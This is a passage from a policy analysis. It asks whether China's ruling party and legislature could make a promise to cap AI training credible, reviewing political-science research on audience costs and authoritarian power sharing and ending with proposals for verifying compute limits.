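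Fehrs argues in *Keep Your Enemies Closer* that a legislature can generate audience costs even in a non-democracy, if its seats are contested. In his statistical test, legislative competition explained whether targets believed a threat better than regime type or the executive's democratic features did. If Fehrs is right, the National People's Congress probably adds little to the credibility of China's promises, because no organised opposition competes for its seats.

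### Estimates that do not start from regime type

Most of these researchers infer from a country's institutions how severely its leader would be punished. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) instead estimates the penalty for each country from its behaviour in disputes, then examines which institutions go with a large penalty.

In Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's model, two countries are at peace, in crisis or at war. Each month, both choose how hostile to be, taking into account what the other is likely to do later. A country incurs its audience cost if it backs down while its opponent stands firm. They fitted the model to 179 pairs of countries over the 180 months from 1993 to 2007, looking for the audience costs that best explained when countries started disputes and when they backed down, after allowing for factors such as military strength and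 trade.

All the estimates were negative, which suggests that leaders everywhere face a penalty for backing down. The penalties were larger on average in democracies than in autocracies, but the usual measures of democracy predicted them only weakly. Autocracies with no legal way to remove the leader, such as Saudi Arabia, averaged about −8. Those with a legal way, including China and Vietnam, averaged −12. Among countries that were at least partly democratic, those with an international rival, including the United States, averaged −14. Those that had no rival and directly elected their chief executive averaged −17.

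The units have no everyday meaning, but the gap between the American and Chinese groups is only half the gap between the Chinese group and the autocracies with no removal rules. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that democratic voters give their leaders more leeway in disputes with a rival. If so, an American president might also find it easier than usual to break a promise to China.

They also checked Weeks's categories. Personalist leaders had smaller audience costs than democratic ones, as she had predicted. Civilian regimes in which a party constrains the leader had slightly larger audience costs than democracies, but the difference could easily be due to chance. These results are useful support for Weeks because they come from a different method, which does not treat a target's resistance as a sign of disbelief.

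However, the estimates can't show who punishes a leader for backing down. They include anything that makes a government reluctant to back down first, such as national pride or a fear of looking weak to its next opponent. China's leaders might therefore have a substantial audience cost even if the Central Committee would never act against them. A legal procedure for removing a leader may also be unusable in practice. The data end in 2007, five years before Xi took power.

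Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco found that audience costs can make a country more aggressive. In 81 percent of the relationships they examined, a larger penalty for backing down made a country more likely to start a dispute, because both sides could expect its leader to stand firm. Larger penalties still led to more peace in most cases, since they also deterred the other side. An audience that punishes retreat makes a leader's threats more believable but might do nothing for his promises of restraint.

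### From threats to promises of restraint

Research on cooperation is more relevant to an AI agreement. In *Autocracies and International Cooperation*, Mattes and Rodríguez (2014) argued that dictatorships differ in how accountable their leaders are, how hard their policies are to change and how much outsiders can see. Those most like democracies in these respects should therefore cooperate more. They found that single-party regimes were generally more cooperative than personalist ones. This qualifies Leeds's earlier conclusion that democracies and autocracies are poorly suited to cooperating with each other, because she did not separate autocracies by type.

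Treaty compliance also varies by type of autocracy. Civilian personalist rulers are more likely than democracies to sign international agreements and less likely to comply with them. Other kinds of autocracy differ little from democracies on both measures. Governments of every type are also less likely to comply when their partner is a civilian personalist ruler, perhaps because they expect that ruler to cheat. If China became more personalist, other countries could therefore become less likely to keep their promises to it, too.

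Neither finding shows that fear of punishment by the elite kept single-party regimes to their agreements. Most international cooperation is also much easier than an AI cap would be. A government can host a summit, send aid or sign a customs agreement without giving up a weapon that its rival might be building in secret.

*Credible Autocracies* (Perry 2021) relies less on audience costs to explain credibility. The institutions that protect party officials from a dictator also make policy harder to change, so another party-based regime can expect an agreement to last. Pairs of states with strong ruling parties were 44 percent less likely to enter a militarized dispute than pairs in which party strength was mixed. For pairs with strong legislatures, the reduction was 54 percent.

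Perry found no such benefit when a party-based autocracy faced a democracy. Those pairs were 61 percent more likely to enter a dispute than other mixed pairs, which is discouraging for the United States and China. The peace between party-based regimes could also have other causes. Many belonged to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War and shared an enemy and often an army command. And avoiding a military clash is only loosely related to keeping a promise.

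Survey experiments can test broken assurances more directly. In *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, Levy, McKoy, Poast and colleagues (2015) reasoned that if people punish a leader for inconsistency, they should also punish one who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. Americans in their experiment disapproved more of a president who broke such a promise. A later experiment with a similar design found the same, but an attempt to replicate the 2015 result failed, so the effect may depend on when researchers ask and what they ask about.

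Even if the effect is real, going to war is an unusual way to break an assurance, because it happens in public and may get voters' relatives killed. A forbidden training run could be kept secret, risk few lives and strengthen the country's position, so people who dislike being dragged into a war might not mind it.

Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, studied foreign audiences instead. In May 2024 he surveyed 1,515 American adults, a sample representative by gender, race and party. Each respondent read about a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Takei randomly varied whether the country responsible was China or Japan, and whether the text described the buildup as a departure from that country's earlier commitment, which for China was its promise of a peaceful rise. He asked respondents how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments.

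Because everyone read about a buildup, Takei could separate the effect of breaking a promise from the effect of arming. Mentioning China's earlier promise lowered China's average credibility by 0.40 points on a four-point scale and cut the share of people who said they were likely to believe it by 18 percentage points. The average fell by only 0.16 points for Japan, so Americans were apparently more willing to excuse an ally.

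This is evidence about F, the foreign punishment, and has no bearing on whether Chinese officials would object. Takei's results also suggest that this punishment may be limited. Respondents who learned of the broken promise trusted China's future commitments less but were about as willing as the others to work with its government. Takei told these respondents about the breach, while an American government would first have to discover a hidden training run.

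### Why officials might welcome a secret breach

The reasons Weeks gave for punishing a failed bluff don't apply to a breach that no foreigner has discovered. China's reputation would be intact, because other governments would still think it was complying. The leader wouldn't look incompetent either. If the training run worked, he would have given China a more capable model and gained on a rival that was still limiting itself.

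The Cuban Missile Crisis involved a broken assurance as well as threats. In September 1962 the Soviet government publicly denied any need to put missiles in Cuba while it was secretly sending them there. Khrushchev's colleagues in the Presidium had approved the plan that spring. When they prepared their case against him two years later, they complained that he had risked nuclear war and then had to accept American terms. They don't seem to have minded that he deceived Washington.

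Secrecy also makes it harder for officials to act together. Weeks pointed out that a leader can hardly hide a retreat in a public crisis from his own regime, even if the press is censored. But he could hide a training run from most of the Central Committee. The officials who knew would mainly be those who had approved it or were running it, and they would be poorly placed to denounce it.

Foreigners would also find it harder to judge the risk to the leader. Weeks assumed that almost any audience would dislike a failed bluff, so in her account foreigners needed to know relatively little. To judge an assurance, American officials would need to know what members of the Chinese elite thought about the cap itself. A Politburo that could easily remove its leader would do little to reassure them if most of its members wanted him to cheat.

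Officials might change their minds once the breach became known. The United States could drop its own limits or impose sanctions, and the leader would look reckless and China untrustworthy, much as after a failed bluff. But the elite would then punish the leader only if foreigners detected the breach. If American inspectors had a one in ten chance of finding the training run, p_d could not be much higher than one in ten either, however willing the Politburo was to punish the leader. Better inspections would raise both p_d and p_f.

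Even if a leader's cheating were exposed, it might be too late, because of the power shift problem that Patell and Guest describe. Officials would have little reason to remove a leader whose cheating had already made China the dominant power.

Some officials might still object to a secret programme because it could threaten them. Perry argues that senior members of party-based regimes have to watch for signs that the leader is taking power at their expense. Advanced AI that only the leader controlled might help him monitor his colleagues as well as compete with the United States. Officials who feared this would have a reason to stop the programme even if no foreigner found out. But they would be objecting to his control over it, and he might satisfy them by sharing control with the Politburo and continuing the training.

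## The case that parties and legislatures bind dictators

If a leader offered to share control of a secret AI system with the Politburo, its members would have to wonder whether he would take that control back later. Dictators have this problem with almost everything they promise their allies, from ministries to a share of the oil money. No court will enforce the promise, and an ally who helps the dictator become secure also makes it safer for the dictator to cheat him.

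Since the 2000s, many political scientists have argued that ruling parties and legislatures can help solve this problem. They think these bodies make power sharing possible, meaning that a ruler's allies get both benefits and the means to defend them. This research covers promises about jobs, money and property at home, not weapons or treaties. But many officials and investors have relied on dictators' promises, which would be hard to explain if those promises were always worthless.

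### Careers that depend on a party

*Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (Magaloni 2008) describes a game between a dictator and a potential rival, such as a general or a regional boss. The rival first decides whether to build his own secret organisation, which is costly. The dictator then decides whether to pay him off, and finally the rival decides whether to rebel.

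If the rival stays loyal and builds no organisation, he can't threaten the dictator, so the dictator has no reason to pay him. If he builds one strong enough to win, he may take the payment and rebel anyway, because he keeps the money whether or not he rebels. The dictator expects this and doesn't pay. Loyal allies therefore get nothing, which gives them a reason to become a threat.

Offering the rival a seat in the legislature doesn't help much. Jennifer Gandhi and Adam Przeworski argued that dictators use legislative seats to give potential opponents some influence over policy. Magaloni asks what would stop the dictator from ignoring the new legislator's demands or taking the seat away. Legislators from the ruling party usually have to vote as its leaders tell them or risk expulsion, and opposition parties seldom have enough seats to block anything.

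Her solution is a party that controls who gets which job. An official in such a party might expect to run a county, then a province, then a ministry, with each post better than the last. He will put up with a bad year because he would lose those future promotions if he joined a plot and it failed. This works only if the dictator gives up the power to fill the posts himself. The party must also look likely to last, since a promotion due in fifteen years is worth little if the party may be gone by then.

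The dictator can still purge people, but each purge makes loyalty less valuable to everyone else waiting for promotion. If he purges too many, the survivors have reason to start plotting again. In Magaloni's account, this gives him a selfish reason to respect the system.

Mexico is her best example. In 1929 President Plutarco Elías Calles founded a party, later called the PRI, that brought together the warlords who had survived the Mexican Revolution. They accepted the deal because he ruled out his own re-election. For most of the next seven decades, each president served one six-year term and then left office. An ambitious politician could wait for the next vacancy instead of trying to kill the president.

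Magaloni also compared how long different kinds of autocracy lasted between 1950 and 2000. Single-party regimes had a 95 percent chance of surviving beyond ten years. Regimes in which a dominant party allowed others to compete had a chance close to 75 percent. Military regimes had a chance under 10 percent, and half of them ended within five years.

These are raw survival rates, which don't adjust for wealth, foreign support or the strength of the police. The Soviet army kept several of Eastern Europe's single-party regimes in power, for instance. A regime can also last for decades while its leader betrays the people in it, as the Soviet Union did under Stalin and China did under Mao. Magaloni suggests that some successful parties may go through a phase of heavy purges early on, but officials who lived through that phase had no promise they could rely on.

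Magaloni's account of elections also shows that a regime can last without binding its leader. Where other parties can legally compete, a senior official who falls out with the dictator can leave and run against him, which is much safer than a coup. The dictator therefore has to offer his colleagues more to keep them. Yet these regimes did not last as long as single-party ones, where officials do not have this option. Members of China's Politburo cannot found a rival party. If Magaloni is right, they have less bargaining power over their leader than senior Mexican politicians had, even though China's regime is of the more durable type.

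The theory also requires a party that people expect to last, and many ruling parties do not last. Meng (2019), in *Ruling Parties in Authoritarian Regimes*, examined dictatorships worldwide from 1946 to 2008 and found that most ruling parties did not survive the founding leader's death or departure, including many that scholars had classed as the leading parties of single-party regimes. Officials in such a party would have little reason to plan their careers around it.

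*Constraining Dictatorship* (Meng 2020) contrasts Guinea and Tanzania to show that the existence of a ruling party may mean little. After independence, both countries had a single ruling party, a legislature that met regularly, and elections on schedule. When Guinea's president, Ahmed Sékou Touré, died in 1984, the army seized power, disbanded the party and dissolved the legislature. Tanzania's founding president, Julius Nyerere, retired the following year and handed over power peacefully, and the same party still governs.

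Meng attributes the difference to rules and appointments that gave other politicians power of their own. Tanzania's constitution came to limit presidents to two terms and make the vice president the successor if a president died. Its presidents regularly appointed other politicians as vice president and defence minister. Sékou Touré had no prime minister or defence minister for more than half his time in office, and the defence ministers he appointed served less than three years on average. A politician who holds a powerful ministry for years can build a following, and others can rally around him if the president breaks his promises.

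China's Communist Party passes the test of outliving its founder. It existed for 28 years before it took power in 1949, and it has governed for half a century since Mao's death. This fits the finding in *All Power to the Party* (Zeng 2021) that parties born of revolution tend to be the strongest and parties created to support a sitting dictator the weakest. But a party strong enough to survive Mao could still lose its ability to constrain a later leader.

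### How party members protect their investments

An investor in a dictatorship has to worry that the ruler will seize the factory once it is built. Gehlbach and Keefer (2011), in *Investment without democracy*, argue that a well-organised ruling party can reduce this fear by helping its members to act together. In their model, a member whose property the ruler seizes can resist, but will suffer badly for it unless enough others resist too. All party members learn when the ruler robs one of them, while outsiders know only about their own losses, so the ruler can rob outsiders one at a time.

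To see how the protection works, suppose a country has 200 investors with equal amounts of property, and resistance is safe only if more than 20 people join in. The ruler can rob 20 party members without resistance, but if he robs a 21st, they will all fight back. He could instead rob the whole party and accept the fight. Fighting destroys some of the property and lets the members recover part of the rest, so suppose he ends up with a quarter of what he took.

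In a party of 80, the ruler gains nothing by robbing everyone, because he would get a quarter of their property. That equals the property of 20 members, which he could take without a fight. In a party of 100, he would get the equivalent of 25 members' property, so he would rob everyone. The largest party that can protect its members therefore has 80 people, and even then each of them has a one in four chance of losing property to the ruler.

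The party in this example could not protect all 200 investors by admitting them. Its members are safer than other people partly because the party is small enough that robbing all of them would not be profitable. A 2007 draft of Gehlbach and Keefer's article shows that creating a party changes nothing unless its members also expect one another to invest.

Gehlbach and Keefer use China after Mao as their main historical case. Mao had discouraged officials from organising among themselves. During the Cultural Revolution he turned the Red Guards, who were outside the party hierarchy, against his opponents within the party, and many thousands of officials lost their posts or went to prison. After his death, Deng Xiaoping introduced compulsory retirement and clearer rules for judging and promoting officials. The party also sent its confidential news reports to more people, including provincial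 leaders. Officials could now see more easily how the leadership was treating their colleagues.

Meanwhile, local officials were putting money into township and village enterprises, which local governments owned and usually leased to managers. These firms accounted for 13 percent of China's fixed investment in the 1980s. Officials could have paid the profits to themselves or their families, but they reinvested much of the money, even though no law prevented higher levels of government from taxing the gains away. Gehlbach and Keefer think the party's new rules gave officials the confidence to reinvest. They also cite research by Li and Zhou, which found that between 1978 and 1995, provincial leaders were more likely to be promoted, and less likely to lose their jobs, if their provinces' economies did well. Officials would need to see roughly this pattern before they trusted a promise about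 their careers.

Other economists credit the fiscal reforms of 1980, which let local governments keep any revenue above a set amount. Gehlbach and Keefer object that Beijing reversed these reforms in the early 1990s, after which private investment grew even faster. But the reversal is also a problem for their own theory, because the central government changed the terms after local officials had invested on the old ones, and the officials did not revolt. Much of the later investment came from people outside the party, who have no protection in the basic model. Gehlbach and Keefer's explanation is that outsiders had better access to information by then and that party officials had good reasons to provide the roads and services they needed.

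China was also opening its markets, freeing its farmers and letting in foreign capital during these years, so this one case can't show how much of the boom came from changes to the party. But many Chinese officials acted as if their property was fairly safe, even though no independent court protected it.

### What meetings add to a threat of revolt

Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, start from the fact that a dictator's allies can punish him only by rebelling in favour of someone else. Parties and politburos can make the threat of rebellion more effective, but they can't replace it.

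A hypothetical ruler has 100 units of income to divide and promises his allies 40. If he cheats, he gives them 10 and keeps 90. A revolt would give the allies 60 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed.

If a revolt has a probability p of succeeding, it is worth 60p to the allies on average. Once he has cheated them, they can have 10 by staying quiet, so they should revolt only if

60p > 10

which means that p has to be greater than one in six. With a 30 percent chance of success, a revolt is worth 18 and the allies have good reason to fight. With a 10 percent chance it is worth only 6, so they take the 10 and keep quiet. The ruler can work this out too, and he cheats. The party congress may meet in both cases, with the same speeches and unanimous votes.

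The ruler also has to fear the revolt. If he cheats and wins the fight, he can keep all 100. With a 70 percent chance of winning, cheating is worth 70 to him on average, more than the 60 he keeps by being honest. A 30 percent chance of overthrow therefore deters him only if losing power would be much worse than having no income. If he considers exile or prison as bad as losing 50, cheating is worth 55 on average (70 minus 15), and he does better by keeping his promise.

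So far the allies have always known whether the ruler cheated. But dictators keep many secrets, and an ally who receives less than usual may not know why. Suppose a bad year leaves only 25 units to divide. An honest ruler who still gives his allies 40 percent will pay them 10, the same amount a cheating ruler would pay them in a good year.

In the bad year, the allies should accept the 10. A successful revolt would give them 60 percent of what there is, or 15, and a 30 percent chance of that is worth only 4.5. In the good year, they should revolt. If they can't tell which kind of year it is, they may overthrow an honest ruler or let a dishonest one claim a bad year every time.

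Regular meetings help because the ruler has to show his allies the accounts. If he stops calling the meetings or breaks their rules, his allies can see that and know something is wrong. Boix and Svolik therefore expected dictators with such institutions to stay in power longer and survive economic downturns better, and their data on leaders' time in office supported this.

However, meetings are of little use if the allies are too weak to act on what they learn. Boix and Svolik predict that rulers will abandon institutions once power shifts strongly in their favour. To test this, they used the end of the Cold War and a country's dependence on a few exports as signs of a change in the balance of power between ruler and allies. Whether countries had legislatures varied as they expected. Both measures are very indirect, since neither shows how likely a revolt was to succeed.

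They also studied the Soviet Politburo, where the change is easier to see. Its formal meetings became rare in the late 1930s, when Stalin had the power to have its members shot and used it against several. After his death, his successors resumed regular meetings.

Boix and Svolik doubt that shared expectations are enough to restrain a ruler when people who join a failed plot may die for it. They think his allies look first at who has the power and what they stand to gain. Some other scholars put more weight on expectations. In one common view, a constitution or a party rule can restrain a ruler because everybody knows when he has broken it and expects everybody else to react.

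Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) write in *Authoritarian Power Sharing* that institutions that depend on the threat of force are common. They distinguish power sharing from handing out money, because a deal shares power only if breaking it would hurt the ruler. Saudi citizens, for example, have received well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of politics, but the jobs give them no way to stop the government from going back on the deal.

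Rulers with weak institutions have trouble using them to reassure their allies. Seats in a legislature or posts in a party reassure nobody if the ruler can easily close the legislature or fill the party with his own people. In Sudan, the generals who took power in 2019 promised elections within 39 months, but Meng and colleagues explain that nothing in the country's institutions made the promise believable. The army seized full control in October 2021.

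Rulers can avoid the trap by letting their allies control some of the guns. A defence minister with his own following can threaten a coup if the president tries to push him out. In northern Iraq, the Kurds' militia made it riskier for governments in Baghdad to break their promises of self-rule.

Meng and colleagues call this a double-edged sword, because allies who are strong enough to punish a dishonest ruler may also overthrow an honest one. In the example, honest treatment gives the allies 40. A revolt would still be worth more than that if

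60p > 40

or whenever its chance of success is above two in three. The ruler's promise therefore holds only if the chance is between one in six and two in three. Below that range he can safely cheat. Above it, keeping his word won't save him, so he has every reason to stop his allies from becoming that strong.

A ruler would usually prefer his allies to be too weak to threaten him. He may share power early on because he has no choice, then slowly replace the generals and police chiefs until the chance of a successful revolt falls from, say, 30 percent to 10. His allies may not think any single appointment is worth fighting over. We can't tell from the party's regular congresses whether Xi Jinping's purges have had this effect in China.

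### Which investors benefit

If parties and legislatures bind dictators, investors in countries that have them should invest more and lose less of their property. Wright (2008), in *Do Authoritarian Institutions Constrain?*, separated legislatures that limit what a dictator can take, which he calls binding, from those that don't. He expected to find binding legislatures where the government depends more on domestic investment than on natural resources. A dictator who lives off oil or minerals has less need to reassure local businesses, and can use a legislature to bribe and divide his opponents.

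Wright found that among 121 authoritarian regimes from 1950 to 2002, binding legislatures were associated with higher economic growth and more domestic investment, while nonbinding ones were associated with lower growth. Investors therefore have no reason to feel safe just because a regime has a parliament, and having one may even be a bad sign.

But if dictators create binding legislatures when they need investors, those investors might have been fairly safe anyway. A ruler who depends on local businesses for his income has a reason not to rob them, even without a parliament. Thomas Pepinsky, who wrote the opening essay in the APSA-CP Newsletter's *Varieties of Authoritarianism* (2014), has raised this objection to much of the research on authoritarian institutions, arguing that the institutions may only reflect the balance of power that created them.

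If the 30 percent chance of revolt in the earlier example led the ruler to create a council and also stopped him from cheating, researchers would find that rulers with councils cheat less. Yet closing the council might make no difference as long as the chance of revolt stayed at 30 percent. To measure the council's own effect, researchers would need to compare similar dictatorships that gained or lost such bodies for reasons unrelated to the threat of revolt, and such cases are rare. The same objection applies to the English Parliament that North and Weingast studied, since it gained its new powers after the overthrow of a king.

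Institutions could still have an effect even if Pepinsky's objection is correct. If Boix and Svolik are right, the council helps allies who are already strong by letting them find out when the ruler has cheated, but it won't help weak allies.

Jensen, Malesky and Weymouth (2014), in *Unbundling the Relationship between Authoritarian Legislatures and Political Risk*, agree that dictatorships with some opposition in the legislature attract more investment. They doubt the usual explanation, that these legislatures constrain the leader, because earlier researchers had not shown that they could restrain him, reverse his decisions or remove him. They found that dictatorships with stronger legislatures tended to have better corporate governance rules, but not a lower risk that the state would seize an investor's property.

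Corporate governance rules protect shareholders from dishonest managers and controlling owners. A legislature may therefore help an investor who worries about being cheated by a business partner, but not one who worries about the president. Investors seem to agree. In Good Authority's *What good is a fake legislature?*, Jensen, Malesky and Weymouth report that few of the investors in their survey data thought authoritarian legislatures reduced their risk.

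Wilson and Wright (2017), in *Autocratic Legislatures and Expropriation Risk*, studied the nationalisation of oil. Oil is a hard test for any promise, because a company can't take its wells with it when it leaves. Having a legislature was associated with a lower risk of nationalisation in dictatorships that were not personalist, but a higher risk in those that were.

This may help explain why Jensen, Malesky and Weymouth found no link with seizures. If legislatures are associated with lower risk in some dictatorships and higher risk in others, the two patterns could cancel out in a study that pools all dictatorships. The difference between regimes also fits Meng's comparison of Guinea and Tanzania, since a legislature that only approves what a dictator wants can't protect anybody from him. But it doesn't answer Pepinsky's objection, because where elites are stronger, they might protect the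 oil companies even without a legislature.

Gehlbach and Keefer (2012), in *Private Investment and the Institutionalization of Collective Action in Autocracies*, tried to measure the ability to act together more directly, using the ruling party's institutional strength, whether leaders come to power by regular procedures, and how competitive legislative elections are. All three were associated with higher investment, and there was some evidence linking them to a lower risk of seizure. China has an old and well-organised ruling party but no competitive legislative elections, so it is strong on one of these measures and weak on another.

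The evidence is better for parties than for legislatures. According to *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power-Sharing and Autocratic Survival* (2025), there is limited empirical support for the idea that legislatures keep autocrats in power by making their promises credible, partly because researchers can't measure the key quantities directly. Officials in strong parties and domestic investors whose money the ruler needs are most likely to benefit from these institutions. Oil companies may gain some safety where no single leader dominates.

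### A foreign state has no seat in the party

When a ruler cheats officials or investors at home, the officials can plot against the ruler, and the investors can stop investing or move their money abroad. The American government can't retaliate in these ways inside the Chinese Communist Party, because it has no vote in the Central Committee and nobody there owes their career to it.

A secret training run would also leave the party's own bargains intact. Officials would still get their promotions, and investors would keep their factories. In Gehlbach and Keefer's terms, the United States is an outsider, and the party's members lose nothing if the party cheats it.

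Officials who share in oil money can have their own reasons to oppose nationalising an oil company, even though many oil companies are foreign and have no seat in the party either. A nationalisation is public, and it can hurt local people at once if the foreign engineers leave and production falls. A hidden training run would not immediately hurt people in China in this way.

Foreign governments could try to create groups within China that would lose from a broken promise. Suppose the United States sold China advanced chips on condition that Beijing respected a cap. If inspectors exposed a breach, Chinese companies that relied on those chips would lose money, and so would the provinces that taxed them. The companies and provinces might then press the leadership to comply, much as the English Crown's lenders relied on their friends in Parliament. Their influence would still depend on the leader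 needing their support more than he wanted a model that exceeded the cap.

Strong protection for insiders could also make a cap harder to keep. A company that has spent billions on data centres would see a limit on training as a partial seizure of its investment, and the officials who backed the company might agree. If the party protects these insiders well from the leader, it may also protect them from the cap. A leader strong enough to overrule them could impose the cap, but he could also lift it more easily.

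## The case that incentives and inspection matter more than regime type

An American president who breaks a promise can lose an election, and a Chinese general secretary can lose his post if enough of his colleagues act together. Either might accept that risk if a secret training run could give the country a lasting advantage over every rival. On this view, no domestic institution is strong enough to secure a promise when the gain from breaking it is that large. Whether a government keeps its word depends more on how much it would gain by cheating and whether its rivals would catch it in time to make it regret doing so.

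### How a shift in power breaks a deal

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives the best-known version of this argument. In its model, two states with no secrets from each other divide something valuable every year, such as the income from a territory. Either can start a war to win all of it for good, but war destroys part of it.

Suppose the territory yields 100 a year and a war would permanently reduce that to 80. The declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning a war today, so fighting is worth 56 a year to it on average. Next year, the rising state's chance of winning will jump from 30 to 70 percent. From then on, the rising state could expect 56 a year from a war and would accept no less, leaving the declining state with 44. Even if the rising state gives up the whole 100 this year, that doesn't make up for the 12 the declining state would lose every year afterward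 by not fighting, so it attacks now.

Both sides would do better if the rising state could promise its rival 60 a year forever. The rising state would be left with 40, more than the 24 it would get from a war today. But next year it could get 56 by fighting, so it would have no reason to keep the promise.

If the rising state's chance of winning reached only 50 percent, it could demand just 40, and the declining state would keep 60 without a war. Powell's general condition is that a deal fails when the shift in power is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. Peace saves 20 a year, which is less than the 32 the shift is worth in the first case but more than the 16 it is worth in the second.

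This condition does not include domestic politics. Elsewhere in Powell's article, domestic politics makes war more likely. A ruling faction may fight even when settling would be better for the country, if victory would help the faction stay in power. The temptation is greater where those in power can keep more of the country's wealth. Likewise, a leader might break a cap that was good for his country if he expected a secret AI programme to secure his own rule, so regime type could affect G as well as D.

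How fast power shifts also matters. In a model of Fearon's that Powell discusses, two states bargain over land that makes its owner stronger. They never fight as long as each concession changes the military balance only slightly. A deal can break down when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, makes the odds of winning a war jump, although Powell found that the jump has to be fairly large if war is destructive.

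A somewhat larger training run may produce only a somewhat better model, in which case a government that cheats gains little before its rival can respond. But a single run might instead produce a system that takes over AI research, and the balance of power could then shift too fast for any response. A cap on training would slow that shift if both sides obeyed it.

### From American promises to Chinese ones

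Patell and Guest apply this reasoning to the United States. A rival might attack to stop it from gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way against any rival indefinitely. The power shift problem is that the United States could gain more from using this advantage than it would lose from any penalty for breaking a promise not to use it.

Their model also shows that even a small chance of a restrained government turning aggressive can give a rival reason to go to war now, which is the type shift problem. Suppose the rival would lose 10 units from a war now and 200 from American domination later. It should hold back only if it thinks the chance that the government will turn aggressive is 5 percent or less.

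Patell and Guest write only about the United States and leave open how other countries would need to adapt their ideas. The power shift problem applies to China almost unchanged, because a Chinese government with such an advantage would also have little to fear from sanctions. The type shift problem differs because China has no election that could replace its leader on a known date, which may keep its policy steadier from year to year. But foreigners know less about who will come next, and a leader who stays for decades has time to change his mind.

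Some of the proposed remedies would not work in China. One is to give Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes and decisions to start a war, so that a president who broke a promise would face objections from people he doesn't control. In China, the party controls the legislature, so it would be overseeing itself. Remedies that let foreigners impose the penalty are easier to transfer. A country could keep many of its AI chips in a place it doesn't control, use them remotely, and lose them if it broke its word. Either China or the United States could do this, though neither seems likely to agree to it soon.

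Patell and Guest also point to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which a complaint of serious violation would automatically bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. China and Russia refused to accept that the sanctions had returned, which shows that even an automatic penalty depends on governments being willing to impose it.

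A cap on training has one advantage over the promise that Patell and Guest study. Washington would be tempted to break that promise once it was already ahead and nobody could punish it any more. A government breaks a cap earlier, while the forbidden model is still in training, and rivals who find out then can still respond. F therefore depends heavily on how soon they find out.

### When the prize outgrows the institutions

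A promise holds if G is less than p_d × D + p_f × F, and some invented numbers show when regime type affects the result. Suppose that p_d is 0.8, p_f is 0.5 and F is 10 in every country. Domestic punishment, D, is 20 in a democracy, 10 in a single-party regime and 2 in a personalist one. A personalist ruler's punishment is in fact heavier but less likely, and D is set at 2 because an 80 percent chance of 2 has the same expected value, 1.6, as a 5 percent chance of 32.

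| | Democracy | Single-party regime | Personalist regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected domestic punishment (p_d × D) | 16 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Promise holds for gains below, if p_f = 0.5 and F = 10 | 21 | 13 | 6.6 |
| Promise holds for gains below, if p_f = 0.9 and F = 120 | 124 | 116 | 109.6 |

If a leader would gain 5 by cheating, all three regimes keep the promise. At a gain of 15, only the democracy does. At a gain of 100, none of them does, and the democracy falls short by nearly as much as the others. But if p_f rises to 0.9 and F to 120, all three keep the promise even at a gain of 100. They would do so even without domestic punishment, because the expected foreign punishment alone is 0.9 × 120 = 108.

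Better detection and a larger penalty are both necessary. The democracy would resist gains of up to 25 if only detection improved, and up to 76 if only the penalty increased. Regime type still has some influence. To resist a gain of 100 with F at 120, the democracy needs p_f above 0.70, the single-party regime above 0.77 and the personalist one above 0.82.

Most of the evidence that single-party regimes keep their word better than personalist ones comes from ordinary disputes and agreements, where leaders probably have much less to gain from cheating than they would under a cap on a technology as important as AI. That evidence could be correct and still be a poor guide to how a leader would treat such a cap.

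A foreign penalty of 120 would probably depend on the threat of a return to an unlimited race, which can be very expensive. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. But the race would be expensive for the United States too. If Washington had signed the cap because it feared what more powerful models might do, Beijing might doubt that the United States would resume training them as a punishment.

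### What inspectors would check

Verification would have to establish where the chips are, what known data centres are doing with them, and whether other data centres exist. The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. The two countries could each check the other's compliance independently.

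Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Several sites can train one model together, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could start with simple methods, such as counting the chips in a building and installing cameras to make sure they stay there. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea would be fairly easy to include, but China also makes its own AI chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well.

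Inside a known data centre, inspectors would compare the operator's records with what the chips did. They could rerun part of the declared work and measure power use to check that the totals match. If the records account for nearly all the available chip time, too little remains for a forbidden training run.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six methods that could each provide separate evidence of compliance:

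- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

They think governments could probably get around the three technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress on them. The three that rely on people are available now, but nobody knows how well they would work.

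In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that outsiders can detect most AI facilities with the power of at least 10,000 H100s, mainly by satellite. Smaller ones look increasingly like ordinary buildings. They could not rule out that a government had deliberately hidden a site with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think one near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Public data link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest but would leave around a million unaccounted for.

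A hidden site matters more when the cap is low. A site with 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about three days. Other proposals set the limit as high as 10^27, which the same site would need about eight years to reach. A high cap is therefore much easier to verify, but it also permits much more powerful models. Better algorithms make the choice harder over time, because as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation, the cap has to fall to have the same effect, and p_f falls with it.

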